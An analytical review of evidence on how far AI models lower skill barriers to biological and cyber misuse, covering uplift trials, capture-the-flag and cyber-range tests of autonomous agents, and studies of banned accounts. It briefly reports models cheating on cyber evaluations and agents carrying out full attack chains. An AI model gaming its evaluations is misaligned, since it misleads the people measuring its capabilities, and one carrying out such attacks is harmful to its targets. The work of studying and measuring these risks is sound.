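Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate was 0.7%, so forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill with only about twice the risk. This makes sense, since skill is only one of the barriers to misuse.

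The 2025 panel likewise expected other barriers to make up for the loss of skill barriers. Its median expert thought the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a certain virus, but that well-protected models and compulsory checks on people who order synthetic DNA would bring it back to 0.4%.

### Developers' trials in 2026

AI developers have since tested newer models, mostly on written plans. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons, so the participants weren't novices in the usual sense. They had up to 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

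Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 fatal errors on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. People who had only the internet did significantly worse than those with Mythos Preview. But even the best plan had two fatal errors. A plan with four fatal errors works no better than one with six unless someone can find and fix them, and an expert is more likely to do that than a beginner.

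When Mythos Preview worked alone as an agent, its five plans averaged 4.0 fatal errors, about the same as the plans from biologists who used it. Zhang and colleagues also found that people often added nothing to the models' answers, but the biologists using Mythos Preview had doctorates in their field.

The groups contained between five and 12 people or runs, so small differences between them mean little. For example, people using Claude Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than those using its successor, but the Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day to use their 16 hours.

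Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using AI. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from them, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model. Only five teams took part and none worked without AI, so the exercise can't measure uplift. The results suggest, though, that AI can largely make up for a lack of specialist knowledge in people who already have good general training.

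In tests of dangerous uses of the same model, people who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others tended to carry them into later steps. Some of the errors were large, including quantities that turned out to be guesses.

Anthropic treats its recent models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether the models can do this, and that it has chosen the cautious assumption. This choice is about safeguards and doesn't show that novices succeed.

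The developer Reflection published a newer trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026. Twenty people wrote plans for a virology task, ten with a pre-release version of Reflection's model Beam and ten with an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked whether each plan covered 14 necessary areas. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the result wasn't statistically significant.

Reflection's choice of comparison matters because a developer about to release a model needs to know how much it adds to those already available. The added uplift can be close to zero even if the new and existing models both help novices far more than the internet does. If every developer compared its model only with the latest rival, each increase could look small while the total uplift became large. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

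### What a trial from 2025 can say about newer models

Laboratory trials are slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the models in the trial were no longer the best available. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for such a trial.

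Cost is less of an obstacle. According to the post on METR's website, the trial cost $1.9 million, while two well-known sets of biology test questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost doesn't depend on the number of models, so adding another is cheap. It is harder to find people who can run a laboratory full of beginners. The post proposes a large trial about every six months, separate from any one company's releases, to check whether the quicker tests' results are still meaningful.

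This would work if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

Some of the 2025 results should last. The 6.6% success rate with the internet alone doesn't depend on any AI model, and it settled part of an old argument about what novices can do without AI. Researchers can use it as a baseline if a later trial finds, for example, that 20% succeed with AI. The next model also won't change how long cells take to grow or the need for hands-on practice.

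The effect of AI is much less likely to last. Better models may stop making the errors seen on the DNA task, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems already make fewer of them. If a newer model had solved that task for everyone in the AI group and changed nothing else, the success rate on the full sequence would have been 18%, the share who produced the virus, instead of 5.2%. A rate of 18% is nearly three times the rate with the internet alone. To go beyond it, AI would also have to help more people at the bench, or save them enough time on one task to practise another.

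The trial's conditions could also have made AI look more or less useful than it would be to someone with bad intentions. Participants couldn't study at home, had eight weeks and were new to using AI for this purpose. A determined person could take longer, and other people might build better tools around a model in the months after its release. But participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case, or applying it to systems that automate laboratory work. None of the participants could hand the physical steps to a machine, so the trial is evidence only about step-by-step assistance.

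It also provides little evidence about trained people. The post on METR's website calls for trials in which teams of experts work on new problems. These would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success on a new problem is harder to define.

After seeing the result, the forecasters expected only slow progress. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave answers between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a narrow range given that their earlier predictions had been wrong by a factor of five.

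## Experiments on hacking tasks: novices with chatbots, then agents alone

Unlike laboratory work, hacking happens entirely on computers, so researchers can give the same task to novices with a chatbot and later to an agent. RAND has done both, and the agent did far better than the novices.

Most of these experiments use capture-the-flag challenges, which are also common in security training. The organisers set up a computer system with a weakness and hide a "flag", usually a short string of text, that participants can reach only by exploiting the weakness. Submitting the flag counts as success, so the outcome is clear, and the organisers can keep everything inside a controlled environment. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes these challenges as the de facto benchmark for AI agents in security.

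### Novices with 2025 chatbots

The AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much chatbots help people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It had 157 participants, some of them novices and some with a technical background. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Participants attempted three "attack chains", each a series of questions that together make up a complete attack on a practice system.

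Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and most estimates of AI's effect on finishing a whole chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

An 18-point gain would be important if it were real, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. Suppose the 157 people had split evenly into four groups of about 40, and that 20% of the novices finished without AI and 38% with it. The confidence interval for the gain would run from slightly below zero to about 37 points. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even less certain. With groups that small, it could easily be off by nearly 30 points in either direction. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy chain. Aguirre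 and colleagues call the evidence that novices gain more "limited", which seems right, though the result matches the pattern in ordinary jobs, where novices often gain most.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither figure was statistically significant, and both are hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who otherwise would not have, their slow times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the figure would understate how much time AI saved the others.

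### Getting started

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step. Motivation probably matters as much here as it does in tutoring, since a novice who doesn't know what to type into an unfamiliar system is quite likely to give up.

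*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports a similar result from a study of a novice who practised on such challenges with an agent's help. The agent lowered the barrier to entry mainly by giving the novice a structured way to approach the task. This explanation matches RAND's, though the study was much smaller and examined education rather than misuse.

Part of the onboarding pattern could be an illusion, though, because AI changes who reaches the later questions. Suppose that without AI, 10 of 40 novices get past the first question, and 6 of those 10 answer the second. With AI, the same 10 people do slightly better on the second question, and 7 answer it. Another 10 weaker novices also get past the first question, and 4 of them answer the second. The success rate among people who reach the second question falls from 60% to 55%, even though AI helps both groups and the number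 who answer it rises from 6 to 11. Anyone who looked only at the success rates would conclude that AI stopped helping after the start.

If the onboarding explanation is right, chatbots in 2025 mostly increased the number of people who could begin an attack and did little to improve their chance of finishing. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers focus on not enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies prepare for attackers who persist longer. They also want researchers to measure uplift on the bottleneck tasks, which are the limiting steps in the chain model, because a little extra help there could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

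The trial's result fits poorly with the prediction that a chatbot should help more with computer tasks than with laboratory ones. Like the big laboratory trial, which used models from the same period, it found no clear effect on whether participants finished. One reason may be that the laboratory trial had removed the models' filters, while half of RAND's AI users ran into refusals. Another may be that hacking gives worse feedback than most computer work. A failed attack may produce no message, which leaves the novice with nothing to paste into the chat.

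### Novices with ready-made code

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied a narrower kind of help, code written by AI models. They designed eight tasks an amateur might try, divided each into steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible. Most of the ten mid-2025 models they tested produced functionally complete code. The models seldom refused steps that looked harmless on their own.

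Thirty-eight novices then made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.71, so the code probably helped, but the benefit could be very small or almost two steps. The code group completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, the group would do at least that well by chance about 3.5% of the time.

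A second analysis was less conclusive. It calculated an effect for each of the eight tasks and combined them to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person with the code gets further than a randomly chosen person without it. This chance would be 50% if the code had no effect. The estimate was 59%, with an interval from 46% to 72%, which is in the same direction as the first analysis but doesn't rule out no effect. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks, which is a reasonable explanation but also means that the result might be different with eight other tasks.

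Among participants who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had it. That may overstate how much the code helps weaker participants. If luck affects each attempt, some of the people who did badly without the code were just unlucky, and they would tend to do better on their next attempt even without help.

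The opposite pattern appeared in a large security industry competition. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. The contest had 36 challenges and 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. Teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less skilled teams got much weaker results from their agents.

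The groups weren't randomised, so the elite teams that used agents may have had the best engineers or built better agent software. In that case, the 4.1 figure partly reflects the teams themselves. But the result doesn't really contradict RAND or Che and colleagues, who gave everyone the same help with a fixed task. In an open contest, teams have to choose and set up their own agents, and skilled people are better at that. How long this advantage lasts depends on how much setup agents need.

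### The same challenges, given to an agent

In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of under $20. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of security in their prompts and intervened only to deal with frozen processes.

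In the trial, both novices and fairly technical people had up to eight hours and a leading chatbot, but almost never solved the harder challenges.

This is the most direct published evidence on whether autonomy lowers the skill barrier, because people and agents attempted the same tasks. Other comparisons gave them different tasks, so a difference in results might reflect the difficulty of the tasks. The agent also replaced the operator's skill almost completely, as expected from the argument about delegation. The person only had to install a program, state the goal and occasionally restart something. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation still puts off some non-technical people, but a chatbot can help with that too.

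The main complication is that RAND changed two things at once:

| | People with a chatbot | Agent with minimal supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Models from 2025** | Almost nobody solved the harder challenges | RAND did not test this |
| **Models from April 2026** | RAND did not test this | Solved every challenge in under an hour |

The agent was more autonomous than a chatbot, but it also ran on better models. Testing novices who follow a 2026 chatbot's instructions (the bottom-left cell) would help separate these two effects. If most of them still failed, autonomy would be the main reason for the agent's success. If most succeeded, better models would explain nearly all of it. Testing a 2025 agent alone (the top-right cell) would also help, and is still possible in principle because coding agents already existed that year.

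The models improved. According to CyberScoop, no language model could solve a single expert-level capture-the-flag problem before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level problems. So a 2025 agent would probably have failed at least some of RAND's harder challenges. The better models and the switch from novices to agents probably both mattered, since a better model makes fewer mistakes at each step and an agent can retry a step far more often than a tired novice can. But RAND's results can't separate their effects.

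The division between autonomy and knowledge matters a lot for choosing safeguards, though hardly at all for judging what a novice can do now. Requiring a person to approve or carry out each step would stop many novices if they depend on the model's autonomy. If the model's knowledge is enough by itself, the rule would slow them down only a little and would inconvenience everyone else.

RAND's researchers, who aren't novices, also ran the agent themselves. They avoided giving it expert advice, but a real beginner might describe the goal badly or abandon a run that was going well. A challenge also makes the beginner's part easier than usual, because the organisers have already chosen the target and defined the goal, and the flag shows clearly whether the attack worked. Users of Anthropic's coding agent normally make most of the decisions about what to do, but in a challenge the organisers make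 nearly all of them in advance.

The experiment also had a small flaw. In at least one run, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. This probably made the average run look a bit faster and cheaper, but it is unlikely to explain the overall result.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI uses METR's method to measure the rate of improvement, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show. The method bases a task's length on the time a human expert needs to complete it. The tasks in AISI's "narrow" collection are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

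AISI mostly reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This is stricter than METR's usual 50%. Under Ord's constant-rate model, the 80% length is about a third of the 50% length. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% length of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time from METR's results for ordinary software tasks over the same period. A study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts, found a somewhat slower pace, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety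 researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Over two years, a doubling time of eight months multiplies task length by 8, while one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34.

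Two models released in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. The institute couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. Of the only six tasks that were eight hours or longer, Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, so AISI couldn't use them to find where either model would start to fail.

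AISI had also been stopping each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. This fixed limit makes models comparable over time, but it cuts off the long tasks that would show what the newest models can do. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week.

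In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% length from roughly 2 hours to 14. (The longest task in the collection had been 12 hours in May, so unless AISI had added longer ones, 14 hours is an extrapolation.) For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger limit. If the doubling time were 4.7 months with the small limit, it would be about 2.9 months with the larger one.

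So there isn't one correct doubling time. A trend measured with a small token budget partly reflects how efficiently the models use tokens. Attackers can choose their own budgets, so the larger limit seems more relevant to misuse. Progress is also less even than a smooth curve suggests, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

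AISI found that leading open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap has not widened since, open-weight models could probably solve RAND's challenges by the end of 2026.

### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI also tests agents on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which an attack takes many steps. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete a second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both ranges were small networks with no active defence, and the models began with access to them.

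The institute then built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This range has stronger security than the earlier ones, and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. The agents received a goal and no further help from people.

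*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price per token, AISI's old limit of 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, and few serious criminals would give up after spending that.

These results have many limitations, most of which AISI noted itself. The developers had disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. AISI had switched off one standard protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the set-up gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' systems, did not use cloud services. However, the agents might have done better with a larger budget, better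 agent software or a person steering them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Results on real products are more mixed. The security testing company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of challenges rated easy, 30% of those rated medium and 39% of those rated hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, called "elite". GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest range every time but failed on most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges, so success on a range doesn't mean that an agent can break into every system.

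(It is a little odd that the model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. People's sense of what is difficult doesn't match an agent's very well, which is also a problem for measuring tasks by how long people take.)

Some successes may be the result of cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that gets credit without doing the task as intended will look more capable than it is, unless the testers read the records and notice. Cheating is slightly harder to define in a misuse test, because a real attacker wouldn't mind if the agent found an unfair shortcut, but a shortcut that exists only in the test is a problem.

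### Nobody defending the target

The biggest weakness these tests share is that no person or AI responds to the attack. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for an intruder or trying to remove one. RAND's challenges had no defenders at all.

An agent attacking a passive target can fail fifty times and try again, and retries are one of the main reasons agents do well. A defender who notices the third failure may end the attempt. Long attacks also give defenders more chances to notice. If, for illustration, a security team had a 10% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, it would miss a one-hour attack 90% of the time, a 15-hour attack about 21% of the time and a 43-hour attack about 1% of the time. Two models that both score 100% on an undefended range could therefore have very different chances against a watched one because one of them is slower.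 Real detection rates vary enormously between a bank and a small business with no security staff.

The same example suggests that novices with agents are most dangerous to neglected systems that nobody watches or has updated, which are also the systems most like RAND's challenges. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many such systems "very soon, if not now". That is a cautious extension of their result. They don't extend it to well-defended companies, which would require evidence they don't have.

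Undefended tests also leave out AI's help to defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) criticises the standard hacking benchmarks for not measuring defence, and has agents compete in contests where they attack and defend at the same time. Sperisen and colleagues also call for tests with active defenders, and AISI said in May that it was adding defences to its ranges. Such tests are more expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, since a test against an inattentive defender would be only slightly more informative than a test against none.

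### Whether such tests measure risk

A more basic objection is that capability, even against a defended target, isn't the same as risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) uses a standard definition of risk assessment, which involves identifying what could go wrong and estimating how often it will happen and how bad it would be. A hacking test identifies something that could go wrong. It also provides part of the estimate of how often it will happen, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it provides no estimate of how bad it would be.

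How often attackers use an AI capability depends on their reasons for adopting it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list lower costs, the ability to attack many targets at once, ease of use for people without expertise, and a better chance of getting past defences. The harm then depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many new attackers it creates.

Their best example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Language models are cheap and easy to use, and studies had shown that they write convincing phishing emails. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, despite the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave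 out free web addresses. If losing free addresses cut phishing so sharply, the difficulty of writing the emails had probably never limited it.

The studies may also have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. Fluent writing has little value to a scammer who works like this.

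They offer an older warning from image recognition, where researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny, calculated changes to a picture can fool an AI system. The original paper has more than 18,000 citations. But people who want to fool a camera tend to wear a mask instead, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the method to cause harm in a working system.

Both examples are good evidence that a capability can exist for years without attackers using it much. They are weaker evidence about agents. Reported phishing is a rough measure, because many victims never report anything and a count of attacks doesn't measure how well each one worked. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also mention that adoption may be gradual. More importantly, writing an email is only one step in a fraud, and we shouldn't expect improving a step that wasn't limiting to change the total amount of fraud.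 The agent in RAND's re-test carried out every step of the challenge, so the chain model would predict a large effect from it and little from a tool that only writes emails.

The re-test is also relevant to some of the factors on their list. It found a low cost and almost no need for expertise, which are two of their four reasons for adoption, and it suggests a broader base of attackers. It provides no evidence about getting past defences. A challenge also ends once the flag is found, whereas a criminal still has to turn a successful intrusion into money without being caught. If that step is what limits crime, even a perfect hacking agent would add fewer crimes than RAND's results suggest.

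Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend modelling attackers' behaviour more realistically and paying more attention to economics. The risk estimates by Murray and colleagues are the most serious attempt so far to do this. One of their measures is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year. In their estimates, AI increased this total most for amateur phishing and a fairly simple data breach, which are near the bottom of their scale of attacker skill, and reduced it slightly for top-level espionage. This is what we would expect if agents mainly bring in new people. But the estimates rest largely on simulated experts, so they can't show whether attackers really behave that way.

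A low-skilled attacker used coding agents to breach 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). This is a counterexample to the claim that success in hacking tests never carries over to real networks, but it doesn't show how many people have tried the same and failed.

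## Evidence from banned accounts and criminal forums

Hacking tests suggest that a novice with an AI agent could break into a neglected network, but they don't show how many novices want to, whether those novices think of using AI, or what they ask it to do. Records of real offenders are better evidence on these points. The two main kinds are AI companies' files on banned users and posts on cybercriminal forums, and so far they give quite different impressions.

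### What a list of banned accounts leaves out

Experiments mostly measure one factor in the formula for expected successes, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Records of offenders can help estimate the other factors: how many people are willing, what share of them are able, and how often they try. These records also show what people do when no researcher has set the task.

But a company only knows about the offenders it catches. Suppose it bans 1,000 accounts for hacking one year and 2,000 the next. Hacking may have doubled, the company may have twice as many customers, or it may have better investigators. The company can't tell which without knowing how many offenders it missed. The offenders it misses probably also differ from those it catches, since careful criminals are harder to catch.

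A list of bans also has no comparison group. Someone who stole data with a chatbot's help might have stolen it without that help, so even a complete list of offenders wouldn't measure uplift.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a growing number of offenders who seemed to use several AI models. The February 2026 edition added that offenders typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may switch models from one stage to the next. An account that looks harmless to one company could therefore be used for one step of a serious crime.

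### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others too, but the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

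Most of the 832 users wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds used AI to write malicious software, for example, while only 54 used it for one important activity carried out deep inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. It has three parts, which they add together. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply similar parts instead, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but it would hide some cases that a company wants to notice. One is an inexperienced user who means no harm but accidentally produces something dangerous. Another is a criminal who has built a working tool but has no known victim. With invented scores, the two cases look like this:

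| Part of the score | Maximum | Accidental inventor | Criminal with no known victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection | 35 | 0 | 30 |
| How much the model could contribute, and how risky the interface is | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Actual or possible consequences | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| **Total if added** | **100** | **45** | **60** |
| **Total if multiplied** | | **0** | **0** |

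Adding the parts into one score is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate. But as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will work. A rise in the average score could also come from more malicious users, better models or worse consequences, and the total doesn't show which.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, though they concede that better detection may explain part of the increase.

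Better detection could explain the entire rise in the share of serious accounts. Suppose there were 1,000 low-risk offenders and 500 more serious ones in each half. If the company caught 10% of both groups in the first half, it would have 100 low-risk accounts and 50 serious ones, so 33% would be serious. If it then got better at finding serious offenders and caught 25% of them, but still 10% of the low-risk ones, it would have 100 low-risk accounts and 125 serious ones. The serious share would rise to 56% even though the offenders hadn't changed.

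The two percentages may also make a moderate change look dramatic, because they count only the accounts above a cut-off. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points (an invented figure), a rise of about six points in the average score would move the share from 33% to 56%.

Users' activities changed much less than their risk scores. The median account used AI for 16 different techniques in both halves. Some activities inside victims' networks became more common and some preparatory ones less common, but Guru and colleagues report changes of only 6% to 12%. These changes are in the direction one would expect if offenders were relying on AI for later stages of an attack, but they seem too small to explain most of the jump in risk unless a minority of accounts changed a great deal.

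Anthropic could test whether changes in detection explain the increase by running its current detection methods on the records from the first half. If the share of serious accounts in those records stayed near 33%, the increase would be much more convincing. Even then, the study couldn't support its claim that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing, because its sample was chosen for detail and can't be used to estimate a total.

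### Skill and risk

Technically skilled users didn't score much higher than others, which is the result most relevant to the skill barrier. Skill is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was only 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared is about 0.08).

Skill made little difference to the range of techniques people attempted. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users sought help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. In the past, a range that wide might have suggested an experienced team.

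This is what we would expect if AI supplies skill that the user lacks, but there are other possible explanations. One is error in the skill grades, which would weaken the correlation. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who types short, lazy requests may look like an amateur. If half the variation in the grades were error, the true correlation would be about 0.4, which is still not strong.

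Selection could also hide a relationship between skill and danger. Unskilled users who failed may never have attracted an investigator's attention, or may have left too little detail for the study to include them. The unskilled users who remain would then be more dangerous than is typical of unskilled users. The most skilled criminals may also be missing because they avoided detection.

Someone can also ask for help with 16 techniques without getting them to work. In Anthropic's study of ordinary coding sessions, novices reached verified success about half as often as people who understood their task. The risk score doesn't measure verified success, so skill could matter a lot for finishing an attack even if it has little relationship with the score.

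### Chat users who scored as high as agent users

About 80% of the 832 accounts had misused the coding agent Claude Code, but people who used only the chat interface, only the programming interface (which lets other software call the model) or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. If autonomy lowers the skill barrier, people using agents should be more dangerous than people using a chatbot, and these accounts don't show that difference.

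This is odd because the score gives extra points for using the programming interface and for using agents. If the averages really are equal, the chat users must have scored higher on the rest of the score.

The groups may have been too small to reveal a difference. Only about 166 of the accounts hadn't misused Claude Code, and the chat-only group is even smaller if any of those accounts used the programming interface. The chat users in the study may also be unusual, since they had to do something alarming enough to get banned and detailed enough to analyse.

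Guru and colleagues argue instead that the important factor is whether an attacker has built agent software that links the stages of an attack and lets the model carry them out with little human input. Their main example is a suspected state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

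The argument is plausible because the product somebody uses is a poor measure of autonomy. A person can ask a coding agent for one piece of code at a time and run everything by hand. That is level 1 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, even though the product could work at level 4. A group of Claude Code users could therefore include many people who were getting step-by-step assistance.

But the study doesn't test the argument. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for linking stages together, so Guru and colleagues couldn't count how many accounts did it or compare their scores with those of other accounts. They have one striking case and a reasonable interpretation of it. Anthropic presumably has the records for a better test, which would measure how long each user let the model act without intervening and check whether that predicts the harm done. Until someone runs that test, the 832 accounts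 are weak evidence for or against the argument about autonomy.

### What the companies think is changing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the much stronger claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. Anthropic adds that the way of working it first saw in the 2025 espionage operation has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by agent software anyone can download.

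CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises Anthropic's findings as AI removing the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The evidence for that is weaker than the headline suggests. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They show that such operations exist, but not how common they are. Anthropic also estimates how much more harm each attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. These are investigators' estimates rather than measurements, because nobody observed the same attacker working without AI.

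Several of the attackers weren't beginners. They included a suspected state espionage operator and people linked to an established crime group. Anthropic says more specifically that AI has closed a gap in "labor and tooling", and that individuals now run campaigns that used to need many skilled people. An experienced criminal who no longer needs a team is a serious problem. But this is evidence that agents replace labour, and we would expect to see much the same evidence if complete novices still failed.

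Other companies describe similar changes with different emphasis. OpenAI's October 2025 report found people adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using malware that itself relied on AI. In May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use, a phrase that suggests a large number without giving one. Unlike a company that looks only at its own accounts, Google also investigates break-ins for the victims, so it may find attackers who used another company's model.

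Microsoft's annual security report for July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026) puts more weight on speed and cost, saying that AI is shortening attacks and making sophisticated capabilities cheaper. It attributes lower barriers to entry mainly to criminal markets, where people can already buy stolen passwords, network access and malicious software. It expects AI to lower these barriers further, which is a more modest claim than Anthropic's.

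The findings on how attackers use AI in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draw on 11 months of the same Anthropic data, so they aren't independent support for Anthropic. Verizon also checked how original the AI-assisted malicious software was and found that most of it used well-known methods. In the median case, 55 known examples already did the same job. Under 2.5% of the observations involved methods with at most one known example.

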